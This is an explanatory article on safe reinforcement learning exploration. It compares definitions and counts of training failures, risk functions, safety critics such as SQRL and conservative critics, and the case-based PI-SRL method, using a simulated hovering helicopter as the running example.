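# Risk functions in safe reinforcement learning exploration and their effect on failures

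## What counts as a failure when an agent learns by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers use it for robots and other machines whose behaviour is hard to program by hand. An agent that does not yet know how to fly or walk will sometimes crash or fall, and on real equipment that can mean repairs or an injury to someone nearby.

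*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines this subfield as learning to maximise the expected score where reasonable performance or safety matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Much of the work relies on a risk function, a rule that assigns a number to a state, an action or a whole way of behaving based on how dangerous it is. This number is used to restrict what the agent tries. Whether the restriction prevents failures depends on how failure is defined, and researchers use several definitions that can conflict.

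### A helicopter that learns to hover

The running example is a simulated helicopter that has to stay as close as it can to a fixed point while wind pushes it about. García and Fernández (2012) took this task from the 2009 RL Competition, a contest for learning programs, for their paper *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*.

At every time step, the agent receives the *state*, here 12 numbers that give the helicopter's velocity, position, rotation and orientation. It responds with an *action*, four numbers that set the controls. The simulator then moves the helicopter and returns a *reward*. In the version that *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes, the reward is negative and proportional to the distance from the target, so the best possible score for a step is zero. An *episode* is one flight, which lasts 6,000 steps unless the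 helicopter crashes first.

The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning states into actions, and learning means changing that rule so that the *return* goes up. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, which lies between 0 and 1, affects safety because it sets how much later penalties count. With γ = 0.99, a penalty for a crash 500 steps ahead shrinks to less than 1% of its full size, so an agent in a 6,000-step flight can be heading for a crash that barely lowers its return.

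### Why exploration causes crashes

An agent improves only by trying actions that its current policy would not pick. If it had five buttons to choose from, it could press a random one now and then. The helicopter's controls take any value within a range, so the usual approach in continuous control is to compute the policy's preferred action and add a small random number to each part of it. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, call this the simplest and most widely used strategy. In its plainest form the agent executes

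a = μ(s) + σε

where μ(s) is the action the policy prefers in state s, ε is a fresh random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the disturbance.

ε does not depend on the helicopter's state, even though a nudge that is harmless in level flight can cause a crash when the helicopter is close to tipping over. The effects also outlast the nudge. A wrong push tilts the helicopter, the tilt builds up sideways speed, and a half-trained policy has not learned how to respond to the states that follow.

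More noise generally means more failures, but it improves learning only up to a point. García and Fernández varied the noise level, σ, in a simulated car-parking task, with a protective scheme running throughout. With no noise, the car never hit anything and never improved. At σ = 0.0009, it still had no collisions and parked slightly better. The best return came at σ = 0.09, with an average of 78.8 collisions over 500 attempts. At σ = 0.9, collisions rose much further and the return fell.

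Setting the exploration noise σ to zero does not guarantee that the agent avoids failures either. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance in the car's actuators, the car kept colliding with the wall even with σ at zero. Randomness in the environment causes some failures, and a risk function that only limits exploration will not prevent them.

The pattern of the noise matters as well as its size. Independent draws tend to cancel out over time, which keeps the machine near its usual path but makes its movements jerky. On physical robots, jerky commands cause vibration and wear and can be unsafe. López and Cruz drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone. With independent draws, the gripper's greatest distance from its start averaged 24.5 cm per episode. With strongly correlated draws, in which each one resembles the last, it averaged 61.4 cm, with a nineteenth of the jerk.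 Because smoother exploration reaches further, it can run a robot into the edge of its workspace. They measured jerk and task success but not crashes, so their results don't show which kind of noise would be safer for a helicopter with hard limits on position and speed.

### Error states, safe endings and costs

The standard definition of failure divides the states in which an episode can end into two kinds that don't overlap. In an *error state*, the agent's control stops with damage or injury to the agent or anything around it. In a *safe terminal state*, control stops normally. A *failure* occurs when the agent enters an error state. When a car is parking, for example, a collision is a failure and coming to rest in the garage is a safe ending.

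In the helicopter task a crash means crossing any one of four limits:

- speed above 5 metres per second along any main axis
- position more than 20 metres from the target
- rotation faster than two full turns per second
- orientation more than 30 degrees from the target orientation

A helicopter that is still in the air when the episode ends at step 6,000 has not failed. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), which trains simulated walking robots, likewise counts a loss of balance that ends the episode as a fall, but never counts reaching the time limit as one.

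The designer chooses these limits. In a business simulation that García and Fernández also used, the error state is bankruptcy, which the simulator declares when losses pass 10% of net assets. The same machine can have error states in one study and none in another. Daneshmand and colleagues count falls for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but in the *CRAX* benchmark (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) its episodes never end early, so it cannot fail in this sense.

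Failure in this sense is also different from a bad or erratic return. A helicopter that crashes at the same second of every flight has a steady return, so García and Fernández set aside risk measures based only on how much the return varies.

Many dangers vary in severity and do not end the episode. Researchers record these with a *cost*, a signal separate from the reward. Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, assign a cost of 1 for every step a robot spends above a speed limit and, in another task, a cost that grows with how far a foot reaches into a hazard zone. Because the two signals are separate, researchers do not have to decide in advance how much reward makes up for an unsafe event.

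The usual mathematical frame for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function c and a limit d. Write V(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost, with the same discounting. The problem is then to

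maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

from every starting state.

Error states fit into this framework if entering one has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Without discounting, the expected cost of an episode is then the probability that it ends in failure. A limit of 0.05 allows an average of one crash in 20 flights, which is looser than the word "constraint" suggests because it permits some crashes by design. An agent can also exceed the limit. Daneshmand and colleagues gave a standard constrained method a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, but on a four-legged robot it settled at 0.96 falls per episode.

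### Failures in training and failures afterwards

The constraint also applies only to the policy that solves the problem, not to the policies the agent used while learning it. *Training failures* are those that happen while the agent is still learning. To count the failures of the finished policy, researchers freeze it, usually switch off the exploration noise, and run it for a set of test episodes. An agent can fail often in training and rarely in testing, or the reverse.

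A method that meets its cost budget at the end of training may have exceeded it earlier, and a table of final results would not show this. Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained methods on a simulated humanoid that had to move forward under a speed limit. All four were within the budget at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier, one by an average of more than the budget itself.

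The opposite case arises when something else keeps the agent safe during training. Suppose an instructor takes the controls each time the helicopter tilts too far. The training run may contain no crashes, yet the finished policy may crash on its first solo flight because it never had to recover on its own. Daneshmand and colleagues test for this by training with a backup controller that takes over in dangerous states, then freezing the policy and switching the backup off. On their hardest robot, their own method still averaged 90 falls in that test, compared with 939 for a policy trained without any backup.

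The number of failures during training matters when an agent learns on a physical machine, because each one costs money even if the final policy never fails. In a simulator, a crash only requires a reset, so only the final policy needs to be safe.

### Four ways of counting

Even if one looks only at training, there are at least four reasonable counts.

*Total failures in training* is the number of failures over the whole run. It is the measure closest to what repairs would cost. However, it grows with the length of the run, and an agent can score well by avoiding failures through never attempting anything.

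*Failures per episode* is that sum divided by the number of episodes. Since a failure ends the episode, the figure cannot exceed 1 and can be read as a crash rate. But an average over the whole run can hide a large change within it. In one set of pole-balancing runs by García and Fernández, 126 failures fell in the first 4,000 attempts and 117 in the remaining 8,000, so the rate dropped from about 3.2% to 1.5%.

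*Failures before the agent first reaches a success threshold* measures how often the agent fails while acquiring the skill. Daneshmand and colleagues count falls until a running average of the reward crosses a chosen level and stays there for a full window, so that one lucky episode does not end the count. The measure is undefined for a run that never reaches the threshold. Such runs have to stay in the statistics as unsolved, or a method could look safe because its worst runs were left out.

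*Average overshoot of a cost budget* suits dangers that vary in severity. It is calculated by subtracting the budget d from the cost per episode at each point in training, setting negative results to zero, averaging over training, and dividing by d. Tomilin and colleagues use this measure. A value of 0.5 means that the average overshoot was half the budget. Periods under budget don't offset periods over it, but any cost within the budget counts as zero.

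Two invented helicopter runs show how much definitions of failure can differ. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step it spends more than 15 metres from the target, and the limit is 25 per episode.

Run A lasts 500 episodes and crashes in 60 of them. It learns slowly, and 55 of the crashes come before it reaches the success threshold. Its cost is 30 per episode for the first 100 episodes and 20 after that. Run B lasts 1,000 episodes and crashes in 80. It reaches the threshold after only 30 crashes, but it keeps exploring and crashes 50 more times. Its cost is 75 per episode for the first 200 episodes and 20 after that.

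| Count | Run A | Run B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total failures in training | 60 | 80 | A |
| Failures per episode | 0.12 | 0.08 | B |
| Failures before the success threshold | 55 | 30 | B |
| Average overshoot of the budget | 0.04 | 0.40 | A |

(For the last row, run A is 5 over budget in a fifth of its episodes, an average of 1, and 1/25 is 0.04. Run B is 50 over in a fifth of its episodes, an average of 10, which gives 0.40.)

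Which run is safer depends on when training stops. Someone who has only one helicopter and plans to stop training as soon as it flies well should prefer B. If both runs must be completed as scheduled, A will require fewer helicopter repairs, though partly because it is shorter.

### Where a risk function can act

In their survey, García and Fernández sorted the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. The second group contains two rather different mechanisms, so it helps to separate three places where a risk function can act.

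A risk function can score the actions open to the agent, so that the agent rejects the dangerous ones or picks them less often. The agent's goal stays the same. For example, an agent flying a helicopter at 28 degrees of tilt would reject any command that tips it further. This can prevent a crash only if the scores are already right, which is hard to achieve because an agent without prior knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad.

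A risk function can also change the learning objective by subtracting a penalty from the reward, setting a cost limit, or ranking policies by their worst results rather than their average. This affects exploration too, because the agent explores around the policy it is currently learning, but the effect comes late. On two of Tomilin and colleagues' navigation tasks, every constrained method they tracked noticeably exceeded its cost limit during training. They attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

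The risk function can also trigger a switch to another controller. When its output passes a threshold, a more dependable controller takes over flying from the agent until the danger has passed. The survey covers a version of this under "ask for help", in which the agent requests advice from a teacher. The teacher may be a person or a simple program and need not be an expert at the task, but it must exist beforehand. If it learned by trial and error, its crashes also belong in the total.

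## Can an agent learn to predict its own probability of failing?

A filter that rejects dangerous actions needs a danger score for each action it considers. The most direct score is the probability that the agent ends up in an error state if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent can estimate this failure probability from experience in much the same way as it estimates its return.

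### Risk as a second quantity to learn

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined the risk ρ(s) of a state s as the probability that an episode starting there ends in an error state under a given policy π. The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a safe terminal state. In any other state, it is the average of the risks of the possible next states s′, weighted by how likely each one is:

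ρ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · ρ(s′)

Suppose the helicopter is tilting at 28 degrees. A gentle correction has a 10% chance of taking it past the 30-degree limit and a 90% chance of bringing it back to level flight, where the risk is 0.02. The risk of the gentle correction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118. A firmer correction with a 4% chance of crossing the limit has a risk of 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.02 ≈ 0.059, about half as much.

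The agent has to estimate these probabilities. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the estimate for the state it reached, or towards 1 if it crashed. A crash therefore raises the estimate for the last action first. The estimates for earlier actions rise only as the agent passes through the states that led to the crash again.

A large negative reward for crashing would also teach the agent to avoid error states, but Geibel and Wysotzki objected that the designer would then not know how much risk remained. With a separate estimate of risk, the designer can set a limit ω, such as 0.1, and look for the highest-return policy whose risk stays below it.

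Their algorithm does this by maximising a weighted criterion:

ξV(s) − ρ(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s, and ξ ≥ 0 is its weight. At ξ = 0 the agent ignores return and learns the policy with the lowest risk it can find. At very large ξ it maximizes return and uses risk only to choose between policies with equal returns. The algorithm starts at ξ = 0, which also shows whether any policy it can learn meets the limit. It then raises ξ in small steps, relearning each time, until the risk in some state passes ω.

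If return and risk use the same discount factor, maximising ξV − ρ gives the same best policies as subtracting a penalty of 1/ξ from the reward at each failure. But the designer picks an acceptable risk and the algorithm searches for the penalty, rather than the designer picking the penalty and that choice determining the risk.

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried this on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges. The agent slipped in a wrong direction 21% of the time, and the risk limit was 0.13. The policy with the best return exceeded the limit in two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that met the limit in every square outside the error states. Even the lowest-risk policy had an average value of 0.442, only slightly below the best policy's 0.46.

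The second test was a tank that receives liquid at random rates and feeds a distillation column. The controller chooses an outflow at each of 16 steps. The return is highest when the outflow stays at 0.8, and a failure occurs when the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. With a risk limit of 0.1, the learned controllers had a squared deviation from the ideal outflow of 0.02, compared with 0.0484 for an earlier optimisation method that needs a model of the tank. A learned controller that fixed all its outflows in advance had a deviation of 0.0622, so much of the advantage came from reacting to the tank's level. In a harder version that also limited the concentrations of two substances, the lowest risk the algorithm reached was 0.062, so it would have found no policy that met a risk limit of 0.05.

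The tank example also shows why an agent needs to estimate risk separately from return. Holding the outflow at 0.8 gives the best possible return in every run, whether or not the level leaves its range. Geibel and Wysotzki tried a method that measures risk by how much the return varies, and it produced this policy at every setting of its risk parameter.

All these numbers describe finished policies. The tank also overflowed while the algorithm was learning, but nobody needed to count those failures because they happened in simulation. Starting with ξ = 0 does not make the first attempts safe, because the agent can't minimise a risk it has not yet learned to estimate.

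### Safety critics and a place to practise

The grid had few enough squares for the agent to store a risk for each one in a table. The helicopter's state is described by 12 numbers, and the same combination almost never occurs twice, so the agent has to generalise from similar states. A *safety critic* does this with a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns an estimated failure probability.

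Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, used such a critic to filter actions during training. Because "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states", their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), splits training into two phases. The agent first practises an easier task where failures can be tolerated, such as in a simulator. It then learns the real task while the critic screens its actions.

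The practice phase has to produce failures, but training on them can make a critic overestimate risk. An action's failure probability depends on what the agent does next, so if the training data include poor early policies, even a careful action looks dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent episodes in which the critic screened the actions. They also favour actions that score just below the rejection threshold, since those give the most information about where the boundary lies.

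In the second phase, the agent samples several actions from its policy and discards any whose estimated risk is above the threshold. It then picks among the rest, favoring those more likely under the policy. If none remain, it takes the least risky of the sampled actions. In practice, these actions tend to steady the robot but lose most of the reward for the rest of the episode.

The researchers tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time while learning the second task. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, but an unscreened agent learned to turn it better.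 The threshold worked as intended, with the navigating agent taking the long way round the pits at 0.05 and crossing between them at 0.2.

These rates exclude all failures during the practice phase, which lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot. Excluding them is reasonable only if practice happens in a simulator.

*Learning to be Safe* also contains a proof that every policy in the second phase respects the threshold. It makes four assumptions:

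- The critic is exactly right for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The practice data cover everything the agent meets later.
- Some safe action always exists.

The second assumption rules out small chances of failure, such as the chance that a rare gust tips the helicopter over. The third is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the method, because a robot that learns to walk faster than it did during practice will reach states it has not seen. Srinivasan and colleagues use the assumptions only for the proof and do not claim that their experiments satisfy them.

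### How discounting shrinks distant dangers

Most safety critics discount risk the way agents discount reward. If a failure is certain to happen in n steps, the critic's correct output is γⁿ rather than 1, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 0.37. SQRL's defaults are a discount factor of 0.7 for risk and a threshold of 0.1.

| Steps until a certain failure | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.7 |
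|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| 500 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

With SQRL's default settings, the filter allows an action that makes a crash certain in seven steps. It will reject an action at the next step, which is early enough if the robot can still recover within six steps. A legged robot may be able to recover in that time, but a helicopter that has built up too much speed may not.

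Geibel and Wysotzki had already noted that discounted risk is never higher than the true risk. They also interpreted it as what the true risk would be if every step had a probability of 1 − γ of ending the episode harmlessly. Such an episode would last 100 steps on average at γ = 0.99 and about three at γ = 0.7.

Leaving the discount out causes a different problem. If random disturbances give the helicopter even a tiny chance of crashing at each step, it will almost certainly crash eventually. The failure probability over an unlimited future is then 1 in every state, and the critic can't tell a good state from a bad one. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, start from this problem. They show that over long periods, the chance of surviving t steps from state s under a fixed policy is approximately

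c · φ(s) · λᵗ

where c is a constant. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes the policy as a whole, and φ(s) describes how safe a state is compared with the others. Their critic learns both. The formula makes long flights easier to judge: a λ of 0.999 sounds safe, but 0.999 to the power of 6,000 is about 0.0025, so hardly any full-length helicopter flights would survive.

This critic's output is tied more closely to real survival than a discounted score is, but so far that has not made the agent clearly safer. Jang and colleagues report safety and performance comparable to those of other recent methods on standard simulated control tasks.

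### Conservative Safety Critics

A safety critic does the most harm when it underestimates risk, because the filter then lets a dangerous action through. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) trains a critic to overestimate risk. The method has no separate practice phase. The agent receives only its reward and a signal that is 1 on a failure and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets χ, the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode.

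The critic learns by minimising a loss with three parts. Write Q(s, a) for its risk estimate:

α · (− average Q over actions the current policy would choose + average Q over actions in memory) + ½ · (average squared error in the recursive equation)

The last part trains the critic in the usual way, so that an action's estimated risk matches the discounted risk of what followed it. The first part raises the estimates for actions that the policy now favours, and the second lowers them for actions that the agent has already tried. These effects cancel out if the policy favours the same actions as before, but if it favours new ones, their estimates rise. The critic therefore gives untried actions high risk estimates until the agent has tried them and found them safe.

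This makes the estimates pessimistic on average, but not for every action, as *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) points out in a comparison of learning rules for safety critics. A filter checks actions one at a time, so it can still allow an action whose risk is underestimated. The same comparison tested SQRL's rule on a simple system whose safe states are known exactly. The rule identified most of them, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold the researchers chose.

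Bharadhwaj and colleagues recompute their threshold after each epoch, which is a batch of episodes between two policy updates. If F is the share of episodes that failed in the last epoch, the threshold is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F)

With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, if 1% of episodes failed in the last epoch, ε = 0.01 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.0002. If 5% failed, ε = 0.01 × (0.03 − 0.05) = −0.0002, and no action passes because a probability can't be negative.

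The agent draws an action from its policy, checks whether Q(s, a) is at most ε, and draws again if it isn't. If none of 100 draws meets this threshold, it takes the one with the lowest Q(s, a). The agent probably resorts to this often, because ε is only 0.0003 even after an epoch without failures, and a network that has learned to overestimate risk will seldom output a value that small.

The threshold ε may not matter much. In the practical version described in the main text, the agent samples 100 actions and picks the least risky one that passes the threshold or, if none passes, the least risky of all. Either way, it picks the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk, so ε has no effect. The threshold affects behaviour only if the agent stops at the first action that passes, as in the method's pseudocode.

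Risk also enters the policy update, which aims to raise the expected return minus a penalty. The penalty is the critic's estimate of how far the new policy would exceed χ, multiplied by a weight that training adjusts along with the policy. A second rule limits how much the new policy's action probabilities can differ from the old ones. Their *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two policies behave identically, can be at most δ = 0.01. The algorithm shrinks an update that is too large, and skips it if shrinking doesn't help. Small updates keep the agent near states where the critic has data.

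### Failures in five simulated tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran the method on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds each:

- steering a point through a maze with traps
- steering a car through a similar maze
- pushing an upright block with a robot arm without toppling it
- pushing a block with the arm without leaving a marked area
- walking on four legs without falling

Episodes lasted up to 500 steps. In the mazes, the agent failed only after spending 25 steps inside traps. The walking task was so hard that every method started from a controller that could already stand.

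The conservative critic had fewer failures than ordinary reinforcement learning (with or without a fixed penalty for each failure), constrained policy optimisation (which builds a cost limit into the policy update), and a set of 20 safety critics without the pessimistic loss. The largest reduction in failure rate relative to earlier safe exploration methods was 50%, and the conservative critic's reward was similar or better.

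Constrained policy optimisation and the set of 20 critics also eventually brought failures close to zero. The conservative critic did so much earlier, so most of the failures it prevented were early in training.

It is less clear how much of this was due to pessimism. The weight α in the loss controls how much the critic overestimates the probability of failure, and performance barely changed when the researchers tried values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5. The set of 20 critics is the closest comparison because it also screens actions, but it differs from the conservative method in more than the loss.

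Lowering the threshold χ reduced failures and slowed learning, as the designers intended. But the agent still had "quite a few failures" at χ = 0, because the critic's estimates are poor at the start of training and the threshold can't correct them. For the tested values of χ, the average failure rate generally fell below χ after about 500 episodes, or 250,000 steps if every episode runs to full length.

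### Putting numbers into the guarantee

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove three theorems. The first is an upper limit on the failure probability of each new policy, and it holds with high probability at every update:

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · m/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and m is the largest change in risk that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state.

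An upper bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. With the experimental settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × m. The values in the table are for χ = 0.03 and ζ = Δ = 0.

| Largest change in risk, m | Upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 |
| 0.0005 | 0.73 |

The limit drops below 1 only if m is less than about 0.0007, which means no update may change the risk by more than 0.07 percentage points in any state, including states the agent has never visited. The agent can't check this in advance, and the only value the proof can guarantee for m is 2.

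Exaggeration is supposed to close the gap, since a larger Δ lowers the limit. The paper derives how large Δ must be to bring the failure probability below χ, and with these settings it must be more than 28. But its critic's estimates can't exceed 1, so the exaggeration can't be greater than 2. Smaller policy updates would also help, but with m = 2 and no exaggeration, δ would have to be around 0.000000001 instead of 0.01, and learning would practically stop.

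The second theorem shows that the return approaches the best achievable value at a rate proportional to 1/T after T updates, with an extra term for the safety constraint that grows as χ gets stricter. This agrees with the slower learning in the experiments.

The third theorem says that if χ shrinks over time in proportion to 1/√t, total training failures after T steps grow no faster than

√(|S| · |A| · T)

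where |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible states and actions. Growth with √T is good news because it means that failures become steadily rarer. In continuous control, however, there are infinitely many states and actions, so the limit is infinite. Dividing each of the helicopter's 12 state numbers and 4 control numbers into just ten intervals gives 10¹⁶ combinations. After a million steps the formula then allows about 10¹¹ failures, or 100,000 for every step taken. The proof also relies on the same large exaggeration as the first theorem.

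The evidence for the method's safety is its low measured failure rates. The theorems do not guarantee anything about a robot trained with these settings, though that does not make the method unsafe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that the safety guarantee breaks down early in training.

### A critic has to see failures first

Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that zero training failures is impossible when an agent has only a failure signal to learn from, because an agent without prior knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. A pessimistic critic can reduce the number of failures it needs by generalising from each one to similar actions, but it still needs some failures to learn from.

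The agent can learn from failures that happened elsewhere. SQRL gets them from a practice task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried an easier source in the car maze, giving the agent 1,000 recorded steps at the start, each labeled by whether the car was inside a trap. Failures fell for every method, most of all for the conservative critic. For a helicopter, the equivalent would be logs from earlier crashes, if any are available.

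Failures also become rare as the policy improves, and newer safe steps replace the older unsafe ones in the agent's memory. The critic then trains almost entirely on safe examples and can lose its ability to recognize unsafe situations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) address this by keeping unsafe steps in a separate memory and drawing a fixed share of every training batch from it.

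### What critics of 2025 and 2026 change

Ju and colleagues also train their critic without the recursive equation. It predicts whether the robot will get through the next H steps without a failure. To train it, they label each step in recorded episodes 1 if no failure follows within H steps and 0 if one does. They give steps labeled 0 less weight when the failure is further off, because the link between the step and the failure is less certain.

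The receding-horizon critic is another way to handle distant failures. It is trained to estimate the full probability of a failure within its window and excludes any beyond it, whereas a discounted critic gives failures less weight the further they are in the future.

Ju and colleagues train several critics and average only the most pessimistic predictions, a use of conditional value at risk. When this average indicates danger, their method corrects the action instead of sampling new ones. A formula moves the action in the direction that raises predicted safety fastest, by about as much as the safety condition requires. If the policy puts nearly all its probability on a bad action, 100 samples from it will all be bad, but a correction can reach actions that the policy would never have produced. Training also penalizes the policy for the distance between its own actions and the corrected ones,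 so that it needs fewer corrections over time.

The formula makes a smaller correction for a given shortfall in safety when the critics disagree more, even though they disagree most in unfamiliar states, where the robot may need the most help. The pessimistic averaging partly offsets this, because disagreement also lowers the predicted safety and so triggers corrections sooner.

They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that trained on flat ground, then faced random errors in its actions or sudden pushes, on flat and uneven terrain. The method completed more episodes than either a standard learner trained with varied disturbances or the same learner with a filter that looks one step ahead. When action errors were frequent, the standard learner failed almost every time, while the new method finished a large share of its episodes. The tests used fully trained controllers with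 the correction switched on, so they do not measure how often the robot fell while learning.

The best window was 25 steps, or half a second. A 50-step window did worse, especially under strong pushes on uneven ground, even though looking further ahead should give more warning. More can happen between an action and a fall over a longer period, so the labels become noisier. The critic also became too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, and the constant corrections interfered with walking.

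*Arrive and Survive* (August 2026) is about agents that learn to reach any goal they are given. Such an agent can learn by contrasting the states that followed an action with states that did not. A crash distorts this comparison because it ends the episode, so the states that would have followed never enter the data. The agent learns which futures were relatively common among those it observed, but not how much of the future the crash removed. As a result, it overrates dangerous actions.

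Safe-CRL estimates how much of the discounted future the agent can be expected to survive after taking an action, which the paper calls the action's survival mass. It weights the critic's training by this quantity and adds its logarithm to the policy's objective, so an action that usually ends in a crash scores badly even if the few surviving episodes reach the goal. Safe-CRL improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and walking tasks, using only a one-bit signal of whether the agent had failed. However, it counts a recorded stretch without a failure as survived, even if the agent was about to crash when the recording stopped.

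## Can distance from familiar states serve as a warning of danger?

A safety critic must be trained on failures before it can predict them. Another kind of risk function needs no earlier failures. It measures how far the agent is from states it already knows how to handle, and treats unfamiliar states as dangerous. This approach does need a teacher that performs the task safely, though not necessarily well. The teacher provides the first familiar states and takes over when the agent strays from them.

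The idea goes back at least to a 1998 robot controller by Hailu and Sommer, which García and Fernández describe in their survey. The controller was made of units that each covered a small sphere of states. When the robot met a state outside the nearest sphere, it asked its teacher what to do and added a unit there. In 2012, García and Fernández developed this idea into a complete learning method called PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning).

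### A memory of cases

The PI-SRL agent has no neural network. Its policy is a list of *cases*, each consisting of a state, the action to take there and an estimate V of the return from that state. To choose an action, the agent finds the stored state nearest to the current one and repeats the action that goes with it. Nearness means ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

d(s, sᵢ) = √( Σⱼ (sⱼ − sᵢⱼ)² )

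The sum runs over all the numbers that describe a state, so it has 12 terms for the helicopter. A state is *known* if it lies within a distance θ of some stored state, and *unknown* otherwise. The risk function is a step:

- risk = 0 if the nearest stored state is closer than θ
- risk = 1 otherwise

A risk of 1 means only that the agent has no suitable action in memory. The state may still be safe, so the risk is not a probability of failing.

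The designer sets θ from the teacher's own behaviour, as the average distance between one state and the next while the teacher performs the task:

θ = [d(s₁, s₂) + d(s₂, s₃) + … + d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)] / (n − 1)

The agent therefore treats a state as known if it is within about one typical time step's movement of a stored state. If θ is too large, the agent treats unfamiliar states as known and applies actions that don't suit them. If θ is too small, the agent keeps calling the teacher and its memory fills up.

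The teacher's runs also determine the size of the memory:

η = n + Σᵢ ⌊Dᵢ / θ⌋

Here n is the number of steps in a run, and Dᵢ is the largest distance between the state at step i of the first run and the state at step i of any other run. The brackets mean rounding down. A teacher that always follows the same path needs only n cases. Wind makes the helicopter's flights spread out, and the formula gave 49,735 cases for the helicopter, about seven extra for each of the 6,000 steps.

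### Copying the teacher

Learning starts with imitating a teacher. García and Fernández recorded 100 of the teacher's helicopter flights, or 600,000 cases, and replayed the nearest recorded action at each step, but the helicopter crashed continuously. The nearest recorded action is never exactly right, and the small errors carry the helicopter into states the teacher never visited, where the nearest action may be quite wrong.

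PI-SRL instead starts with an empty memory and lets the copy act. In a known state, the agent uses its stored action. In an unknown state, the teacher acts, and the agent stores the state with the teacher's action. This way, it collects advice for the states its own errors lead to. When the memory exceeds η cases, the agent deletes those it has used least.

In the car-parking and pole-balancing tasks, the agent rarely called the teacher after about 50 attempts, and it had no failures during those attempts. The copy performed somewhat worse than the teacher, scoring −85,130 per helicopter flight compared with −78,036. In the business simulation, it earned 4.02 million euros per episode, compared with the teacher's 5.24 million.

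### Exploring around the copy

To do better than the teacher, the agent adds Gaussian noise of width σ to its stored action in every known state. In an unknown state it adds no noise, and the teacher controls it until it returns to a known state. The width σ, which García and Fernández call the risk parameter, thus affects how often and how far the agent strays from known states. They advise starting at 9 × 10⁻⁷ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. On a real machine, finding that upper limit would cause some failures.

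After each episode, the agent decides what to keep. It ignores the episode unless the total reward is within 5% of the best so far. If the best flight scored −13,940, for example, a new flight must score above about −14,637. For each known state in an accepted episode, the agent then calculates the *temporal-difference error*, which is how much better the step turned out than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

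Suppose the agent estimates the return from state s, V(s), as −100, then receives a reward of −1 and reaches a state with an estimated return of −90. With γ = 1, δ is −1 − 90 + 100 = 9. Because δ is positive, the agent replaces the stored action with the noisy one it tried and raises V(s) by a fraction of δ. If δ were negative, it would leave the case unchanged. The agent also stores unknown states from accepted episodes as new cases, with the teacher's action and the return that followed. The familiar region can therefore grow, and it can also move because the agent deletes cases it no longer uses.

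These rules keep bad episodes from making the policy worse, but they have side effects. A lucky gust can make a poor action look good, and García and Fernández themselves describe the update as risk-seeking. A flight that ends in a crash will usually miss the 5% margin, so the agent discards it without learning that a particular nudge caused the crash, and it may try a similar one on the next flight.

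### Results in four tasks

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on tasks whose actions and states differ widely in scale.

| Task | Numbers in state / action | θ | Memory size | Largest σ reported without failures | σ with the best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 / 1 | 0.01 | 207 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻² |
| Pole balancing | 4 / 1 | 0.02 | 12,572 | not stated | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Helicopter | 12 / 4 | 0.3 | 49,735 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻³ |
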